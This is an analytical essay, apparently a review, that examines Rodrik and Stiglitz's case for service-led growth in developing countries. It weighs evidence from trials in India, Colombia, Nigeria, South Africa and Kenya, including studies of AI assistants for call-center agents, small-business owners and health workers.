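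The other reason is the size of the local market. Suppose the shops in a town employ 100 people, and better stock control allows each worker to handle 10 percent more sales. If the shops pass on the whole saving, their prices can fall by about 9 percent at most. Suppose customers respond by buying only 3 percent more. The shops now need 1.03 ÷ 1.10, or about 94 percent, of their former staff, so six people lose their jobs. As a rule of thumb:

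change in jobs ≈ growth in sales − growth in productivity

A shirt factory that made the same improvement could sell its extra shirts abroad, but the shops can keep all their workers only if people in the town buy 10 percent more, which they will do only if their own incomes rise. Rodrik and Stiglitz conclude that local services have to expand together. If restaurants, bus companies and repair shops also become more productive, their workers and owners can spend more in the shops, and the shop workers can spend more on meals and bus fares. East Asian export industries could grow one at a time, toys first and steel later, regardless of what people at home were buying.

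Balanced growth of this kind does not replace the foreign currency that factory exports earned. People with higher incomes also buy more imports, such as phones, fuel and medicines. Renewable energy could help by replacing imported fuel, but most countries would first have to import the equipment.

Rodrik and Stiglitz calculate how much green investment could add to growth, and a similar calculation is possible for local services. Suppose these services produce 40 percent of a country's output, and their productivity growth rises from 1 to 2 percent a year. This directly raises the economy's growth by 0.4 points. Rodrik and Stiglitz do not expect most small informal firms ever to become very productive, so the gain would have to come from a minority of firms. If those firms produce a quarter of all service output, their productivity growth has to rise by 4 points a year to add the same 0.4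 points. These numbers are invented and leave out gains from people leaving farming, but they give an idea of the scale. Together with the green program, this would add perhaps one point of growth, which is useful but far from the 7 percent or more that South Korea and China sustained for decades.

### Baumol's cost disease

Amirapu and Subramanian, who think poor countries should still compete for export factories, object that services suffer from Baumol's cost disease. Productivity tends to grow more slowly in services than in manufacturing, so services become relatively more expensive, and growth slows as workers move into them. If productivity grows by 4 percent a year in factories and 1 percent in services, an economy that is 30 percent factories grows by 1.9 percent a year. If factories make up 10 percent, it grows by 1.3 percent.

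Rodrik and Stiglitz accept part of this, citing Baumol in a note as a reason to expect slower innovation in services. But the theory describes how fast the world's best firms improve, and a poor country can grow by catching up with them. If a country's shops are a fifth as productive as the world's best and reach two-fifths over 25 years, their productivity grows by 2.8 percent a year even if the best shops do not improve. For poor countries, the difficulty of copying the best firms is therefore a more serious problem than those firms' slow progress.

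American experience also shows that services do not have to stagnate. Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth found in 2003 that labor productivity in US service industries had grown about as fast as in the rest of the economy after 1995, and declared Baumol's disease cured. In the 2010s, productivity in American manufacturing hardly grew. Retail was one of the successes in services, but Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in 2006 that nearly all of the productivity growth in US retail during the 1990s came from more productive new stores replacing less productive ones that closed. This is awkward for Rodrik and Stiglitz, because in a poor country the shops that close would be the ones that employ the people their strategy is meant to help.

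### Evidence from India and Africa

India is the best test case because its services have grown quickly while industrialization has remained limited. In *Growing Like India*, Fan, Peters and Zilibotti (2023) asked whether service productivity had really risen. Official statistics are not a reliable guide because they measure improvements in quality poorly, such as a wider choice of goods or a cleaner restaurant. Growth in service jobs isn't reliable evidence either. People spend a larger share of their income on services as they get richer, so these jobs would have increased even if no business had improved.

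Fan and colleagues therefore built a model of India's districts to separate the two causes. They used household data to estimate how spending changes with income, then essentially attributed to productivity whatever expansion rising incomes could not explain. They found that productivity growth in consumer services, such as shops and restaurants, was an important driver of rising living standards between 1987 and 2011.

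This is the most encouraging evidence for the strategy, since it suggests that local services can become more productive as well as absorb people whom farms no longer need. But the productivity growth is inferred from a model, so the estimate depends on how well the model captures what Indians want to buy. The evidence also does not show that a government can speed up this growth.

The second finding is that the gains from India's service growth went overwhelmingly to high-income people in cities, whereas Rodrik and Stiglitz hope that service-led growth will be inclusive. Cheaper and better services mostly benefit the people who buy a lot of them, and farm families, for example, rarely eat in restaurants. The programs that Rodrik and Stiglitz propose might make service growth more inclusive than it was in India by raising low-skilled workers' pay.

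The evidence from Africa is mixed. In a Harvard Kennedy School report on a talk by Peters and Zilibotti, Miao writes that consumer services are driving growth in Africa, citing their new research on East and West African countries. *The recent growth boom in developing economies*, an earlier study, found that services had raised African productivity mainly because workers moved into them. Within services, productivity growth in many African countries was weak and sometimes negative, much as Diao and colleagues found.

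The disagreement may be partly about measurement. Conventional figures can miss improvements in quality, which would make services look more stagnant than they are, while a model that attributes unexplained growth to productivity could overstate productivity growth in services. In *Skipping the Factory*, Peters, Zhang and Zilibotti (2026) offer a framework for studying whether service-led growth can keep raising living standards, but they still consider the question open.

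### Rodrik's change of mind

Rodrik once doubted that services could provide rapid growth and good jobs as factories had. In a 2014 column, "Are Services the New Manufactures?", he pointed to the skills that software and finance require and the limits of local demand. He and Stiglitz still raise both concerns.

Rodrik's view of services has therefore changed less than his view of industrialization. In 2014 he saw the weaknesses of services as a reason to worry about countries that failed to industrialize. Once he had given up on broad industrialization, he treated the same weaknesses as problems for governments to work on. His earlier arguments are still good reasons to expect modest results.

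A recent projection helps to explain the shift. Gordon Hanson, Rodrik and Rohan Sandhu, who also wrote on the future of development in Finance & Development's *Asia's New Opportunity* (2026), project that in 2036, 66.3 percent of workers in developing countries outside China will be in jobs that do not require a college education and whose output is not traded internationally. No ten-year forecast can be that precise, but even if this one were ten points too high, a development strategy that did nothing for these workers would leave out more than half of the workforce.

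The projection cannot show that these jobs will become more productive, or that services are a better route to growth than factories. A large number of people working in small shops may only mean that a country has failed to create better jobs. The category also includes workers outside services who serve local customers, such as bricklayers. A successful export drive, or technology that made more kinds of work tradable, would change the forecast.

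Indermit Gill and Aaditya Mattoo, economists at the World Bank, argue that developing countries should pursue both manufacturing and services, including services they can export. Given the limits of local demand, this makes more sense than choosing between the two. Call centers, software firms and tourism earn foreign currency, and their staff spend much of their pay in nearby shops and restaurants. These exporters may hire few low-skilled workers themselves, but in the town where shop productivity rose by 10 percent and sales by only 3 percent, a new exporter of any kind could bring the customers the shops lacked.

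## Trials of programs and AI tools for low-skilled service workers

Rodrik and Stiglitz describe three approaches to local services: hiring by larger firms, inputs that small firms could not obtain alone, and technology that assists low-skilled workers. Officials would offer many programs and let the more dynamic businesses come forward, rather than pick the successful firms in advance. The precedent is the US agricultural extension service, which experimented locally and taught the results to farmers across the country.

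The chapter in Ing and Rodrik's edited volume illustrates the first approach with a hiring deal in India and the second with a produce-delivery service in Colombia. Its argument for the third is based largely on AI.

### Who counted Haryana's 44,000 jobs?

In July 2018 the government of Haryana, an Indian state next to Delhi, made a deal with the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber. Officials gave the companies lists of unemployed young people, organized job fairs and cut the time for processing a commercial license from four weeks to two. The deal involved no payments, and the companies faced no penalty for missing their hiring targets. Rodrik and Stiglitz write that the partnership "is said to have created" more than 44,000 jobs in under a year.

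The number comes from Mugulur (2019), *How Haryana is working with cab aggregators to solve the unemployment puzzle*, a blog post for Samagra, the consultancy that designed the scheme. Mugulur writes that the companies "onboarded" more than 44,000 young people as drivers between July 2018 and May 2019. He does not say how many drove regularly, what they earned, whether they already had work, or whether some signed up with both companies.

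In *Servicing Development*, Rodrik and Sandhu (2024) give a much lower figure of 24,000 by April 2019, also based on a Samagra report. Their working paper was published in the journal Global Policy in 2025. If both numbers are right, the companies signed up about 20,000 drivers in roughly a month, after averaging about 2,400 a month. It seems more likely that Samagra changed what it counted. Rodrik and Sandhu acknowledge that nobody has formally evaluated the program, yet their summary table lists it as successful.

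Nobody compared Haryana with a similar place that had no deal, either. Ola and Uber already wanted to expand there, and Ola (2018) announced a goal of 35,000 "entrepreneurial opportunities" when it signed. The drivers easiest to credit to the state are the just over 600 recruited at 14 job fairs, less than 2 percent of the total. If, for example, the companies would have recruited 40,000 drivers without the deal, it created 4,000 jobs.

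Faster licensing is a sensible, inexpensive reform that also helps other drivers. Because officials introduced it first in one district, Gurugram, they could have compared recruitment there with recruitment elsewhere before extending it. But even a good comparison of driver numbers would not show whether driving a taxi was more productive than whatever the new drivers did before.

### Why Bogotá's grocers stopped using Agruppa

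The evidence from Colombia is far better, but it is less favorable than the chapter suggests. Most small grocers in Bogotá buy their fruit and vegetables at Corabastos, a wholesale market with more than 5,300 sellers. On market days the typical owner gets up at 4:30 a.m. and spends over two hours on the trip, and transport costs about 30 percent of a day's profit. Agruppa, a social enterprise, combined orders from many shops, bought in bulk from farmers or the first middlemen, and delivered to the shops.

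Iacovone and McKenzie (2019), in *Shortening Supply Chains for Fruit and Vegetable Vendors in Bogota*, tested the service as it launched. They divided poor neighborhoods into 63 blocks containing 1,620 shops and randomly chose about half of the blocks to be offered the service. Before the launch, they asked every owner in both groups whether the service sounded useful. They could then compare 586 interested shops that received the offer with 536 equally interested shops that did not, so the owners' enthusiasm could not explain any difference in outcomes.

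Shops with access to Agruppa paid 6 to 8 percent less for the main vegetables. Owners who used it saved almost two of their roughly twelve hours of travel a week and had more time for their families. They passed some of the price savings on to customers and kept the rest as a higher markup. But their total sales and profits appear to have fallen, though this result is tentative because many owners kept poor records or did not want to reveal their figures.

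The likely reason is that Agruppa at first sold only five products, including potatoes and onions. Owners still had to visit Corabastos for everything else, and Iacovone and McKenzie report in *Shortening Supply Chains*, their fuller account, that at least half the cost of a trip is the same however much the owner buys. Owners who skipped trips carried fewer other vegetables and sold less of them. After a year, only 16 percent of the interested shops were still ordering. Agruppa needed a wider range to keep its customers but could not afford one without more customers. It closed in January 2018, before it had grown enough to break even.

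Rodrik and Stiglitz report the closure and say that the World Bank's evaluation found promise in the idea, but they omit the apparent fall in sales and profits. An owner who gave up on Agruppa may have concluded that using it was not profitable.

Rodrik later cites unpublished research on iFood, a Brazilian delivery platform that gives 400,000 restaurants tools for finance, logistics and market analysis, in *The Quiet Revolution in Services*, published in the Oman Observer. iFood has the scale that Agruppa lacked, but the number of restaurants does not show how much their productivity rose or how much of the gain iFood takes in fees.

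### Grants in Nigeria and skill certificates in South Africa

Rodrik and Sandhu describe 20 programs from around the world and add a fourth approach, which combines job training with support such as career counseling. According to their table, only nine of the 20 had been formally evaluated. Of these nine, a wage subsidy for very small firms in Sri Lanka failed, and four others had partial or mixed results.

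In 2011, the Nigerian government launched YouWiN!, a business plan competition that offered grants of up to 10 million naira, paid in stages as firms met their targets. The organizers chose some of the winners at random from the semi-finalists, which allowed David McKenzie to measure the effect of the grants in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017). Winners were more likely to start a business or keep an existing one open, and they earned higher profits. Their chance of employing at least ten people rose by more than 20 percentage points, in a country where 99.6 percent of firms employed fewer than ten.

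Rodrik and Sandhu report that the competition created 7,027 jobs and paid out more than 9 billion naira, or about 1.3 million naira per job. They convert the maximum grant of 10 million naira to around $7,000 using the 2024 exchange rate, but it was worth more than $60,000 when the first winners were paid. At that earlier rate, each job cost roughly $8,000. Creating jobs at the same cost for a tenth of sub-Saharan Africa's projected 740 million extra working-age people would take about $600 billion. The cost could be higher, since a larger program would have to fund weaker applicants.

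McKenzie attributes the trial's gains largely to the money, which winners used to buy equipment and hire staff. This complicates the advice of Rodrik and Sandhu, who emphasize coaching and mentoring and warn against merely giving small firms money.

In South Africa, the social enterprise Harambee tests young job seekers' skills and matches them with employers. In a trial, certificates showing their test results raised employment by 5.2 percentage points and earnings by 34 percent. Many South African firms recruit through personal contacts, so a certificate can help applicants who lack them. Some of those hired probably took jobs that would have gone to other applicants, so the effect on total employment is likely to be smaller. Harambee also reports having "enabled" 1.2 million opportunities, but it did not use a comparison group to calculate that figure.

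Rodrik and Sandhu conclude that programs that help firms create jobs tend to do better than those that only train workers. Their cases support this only weakly, because they chose well-documented programs rather than a representative sample. Sri Lanka's subsidy failed even though it targeted employers.

They are frank about the scale of the problem. A program that raised poor workers' earnings by 20 percent would be a great success, but even if a government extended it to the whole economy, it would close less than 1 percent of the income gap between Ethiopia and the United States. The arithmetic is simple:

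share of the gap closed = percentage gain ÷ (rich country's income as a multiple of the poor country's − 1)

If Americans have 25 times the income of Ethiopians, a 20 percent gain for Ethiopians closes about 0.8 percent of the gap (0.20 ÷ 24). Hardly any policy would look good by this measure. But an economy growing at 7 percent a year, as East Asia's did, gains 20 percent in less than three years and continues to grow, while a training scheme or a grant usually raises a person's income once.

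### Is there a strategy here?

Smith complains in the Dhaka Tribune that the policies for services are "very vague" and that Rodrik and Stiglitz would give up a proven method for a speculative one. He wrote in February 2024, before Rodrik and Sandhu's paper appeared, and the 20 programs in it supply much of the missing detail. They still do not form a strategy, because a minister could learn from the paper what Haryana and Nigeria did, but not which program to fund first, how much to spend or what result should count as failure.

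The vagueness is partly deliberate, because Rodrik and Sandhu doubt that anyone can write down best practices for local services. They advise governments to run many programs and expand those that succeed locally. In the IMF's *Rethinking Development* (2026), Hanson similarly calls for industrial policy tailored to services and aimed at both labor supply and demand.

Experimenting makes sense when so little is known, and trials in China's provinces are a respectable precedent. But it requires governments to recognize failure, and a state that accepts a consultant's count of registered drivers as a count of new jobs will struggle to do that. Smith's objection is strongest here, because an ineffective jobs program can continue for years with good publicity, while an exporter that cannot compete loses its customers.

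### Can governments steer technology?

Rodrik and Stiglitz blame automation for job losses in manufacturing, but they present AI mainly as a tool that could help less-skilled workers. For instance, AI could guide a care worker through tasks that normally require more training, or help an inexperienced teacher adapt lessons to different pupils. They accept that AI can also replace labor, but do not estimate which effect will be larger.

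Rodrik and Stiglitz believe governments can influence the direction of innovation because it depends on economic incentives, public policy and the attitudes of innovators. Suppose a software company can build either a program that replaces pharmacy assistants or one that lets them do more of a pharmacist's work. The first program could save an employer up to the cost of each assistant it replaces, so it is worth far more where an assistant costs $40,000 a year than where one costs $2,000. Most innovation happens in rich countries, so companies have good reason to build the first program, and poor countries then receive technology that saves labor, which they have in abundance. Research grants or government purchasing could make the second program more profitable.

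Rodrik and Stiglitz call labor-friendly innovation a global public good, like green innovation. Once someone has designed a tool for village health workers, other countries can use it at little extra cost. A government that pays for the design receives only part of the benefit, so it will tend to spend too little unless countries share the cost. Rodrik and Stiglitz expect rich countries to contribute out of self-interest, because they want to rebuild their own middle classes. They also see a role for Brazil, India, South Africa and Türkiye, whose technologies may suit other developing countries better than those from rich countries.

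The comparison with green technology has limits. A solar panel in Kenya reduces emissions that harm everyone, but higher wages in Kenya mostly benefit Kenyans, so other governments have less reason to pay for tools that raise them. Companies can also restrict access to a tool by patenting it or charging a subscription. A program's effect on workers is also harder to measure than a power station's emissions, because the same program may help workers in one firm and let another firm dismiss its workers.

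Stiglitz has been more pessimistic elsewhere, warning in 2018 that robots would erode the advantage of cheap labor and move production closer to consumers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), he and the economist Anton Korinek went further, arguing that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries had made from joining the world economy. They reasoned that AI saves labor and natural resources, which many of those countries sell, and that a few companies in rich countries may capture most of the profits.

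In another paper, *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz examine when it is worthwhile to steer technology. Steering helps most where governments have no good way to compensate the people who lose from new technology, as in most low-income countries. But once machines have made labor cheap enough, redistributing income works better than trying to preserve the value of work. This would be difficult for a poor country, since most of the profits it would need to tax would be abroad. The 2024 essay doesn't discuss any of this. It cites an earlier paper by Korinek and Stiglitz for the hopeful point that AI can raise wages, although that paper is mostly about inequality and unemployment.

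### AI in call centers, small businesses and clinics

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers comes from *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025). They studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved the most, by around 30 percent. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers think the assistant spread the best agents' methods to everyone else.

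The study covers call-center agents, but Rodrik and Stiglitz themselves argue that offshored services offer few jobs to people with little schooling. A new agent in Manila may be inexperienced but can usually write good English and use a computer, so the finding may not apply to a street vendor.

The study also measures output per agent, not the number of agents. If the volume of customer problems stays the same, a company whose staff become 15 percent more productive needs only 87 percent as many (1 ÷ 1.15). The assistant in the study could only make suggestions to a human, whereas newer AI agents can carry out whole tasks. If companies replaced offshored staff in India, relatively few people would lose their jobs directly, because Amirapu and Subramanian put the share of the country's workforce in skill-intensive export services at under 2.5 percent in 2024. But India would also lose export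 earnings, and local shops would lose customers.

A trial in Kenya studied people closer to those the strategy is meant to help, with less encouraging results. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of 640 small-business owners received an AI mentor on WhatsApp, while the others received an ordinary business guide. On average the mentor made no difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 to 20 percent, but those who were struggling did about 8 to 10 percent worse. Struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, where good advice is more difficult to give and to use. The mentor widened the gap between these entrepreneurs, whereas AI narrowed the gap between workers in a call center, where the same questions recur.

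AI support in Kenyan clinics has looked more promising. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The software, which Penda developed with OpenAI, checked clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, though patients did not report significantly better recoveries. Because these clinicians were already trained, the result supports using AI to check skilled work more than using it to replace training.

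Rodrik and Sandhu's own example does involve less-educated workers. In Uttar Pradesh, an app called mSakhi guided community health workers through visits to mothers and newborns. In a pilot with about 140 workers, those who used it knew more and were better at spotting sick babies who needed referral. However, the main figure Rodrik and Sandhu give under "higher productivity" is a rise in monthly use of the app from 52 to 121 minutes, which does not show that workers got more done. The survey results also came from the organizations that ran the project.

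### Three views of what AI will do to poor countries

In their reply to Rodrik and Sandhu, Amirapu and Subramanian argue that new technologies are "just as likely" to displace workers in local services as in manufacturing. They concede that labor-intensive industries such as construction and tourism could become more productive, but expect the gains to come from technology that needs fewer people. The trials do not show whether they are right, because researchers gave tools to existing workers and did not track total employment. Their claim is probably too strong for hairdressing or care, where much of the work is physical. They may well be right about retail, unless sales grow as fast as productivity.

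The businessman Ravi Venkatesan is much more optimistic. In *The real choice confronting developing countries* (2026), he argues that cheap AI tools can make informal workers productive where they are, without bigger firms or more schooling. He writes that digital advice raises small farmers' productivity by 30 percent on average, and that a vegetable seller can double her earnings in 18 months with simple tools for managing stock and prices. He cites no study for either figure. In Bogotá, grocers' profits seem to have fallen even though they received a discount and door-to-door delivery. A seller who forecasts demand better than her neighbors may also gain partly by taking their customers, and sellers can't all do that at once.

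Venkatesan is more convincing about the risks. The tools have to work in local languages and for people with few digital skills, and dominant platforms could take the extra income through fees. He therefore wants governments to treat AI for informal workers as open infrastructure, much like rural electricity. His manufacturing example shows why governments' choice of tools matters. He describes a garment factory that needs 50 workers with AI instead of 500, and expects suppliers and distributors to employ the other 450. But Rodrik and Stiglitz think export factories have failed to create the indirect jobs that were hoped for.

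In a post for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Rafael Proenca (2026) starts from a more extreme assumption, that AI will become powerful enough to transform rich economies. He argues that poor countries would also grow faster but would initially fall further behind. He agrees with Rodrik and Stiglitz that growth through labor-intensive exports would probably stop working, but his remedy is close to the opposite of theirs. He thinks governments should do everything they can to help local firms acquire AI-enhanced machines, because if robots do most of the valuable work, their owners will get rich.

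Proenca's proposal is a useful challenge to a strategy built around jobs, because a country can steer technology toward low-skilled workers and still fall behind if their labor loses most of its value. But he expects capital to flow toward rich countries, where AI would raise returns, and low-income countries that cannot borrow enough for solar farms would also struggle to finance robots. Those that succeeded would still have to decide how people who owned no machines would earn a living. Proenca does not predict whether or when such powerful AI will arrive. A government that bought labor-replacing machines too early could lose jobs without gaining much growth, and one that waited too long could have neither the machines nor the export income to buy them.
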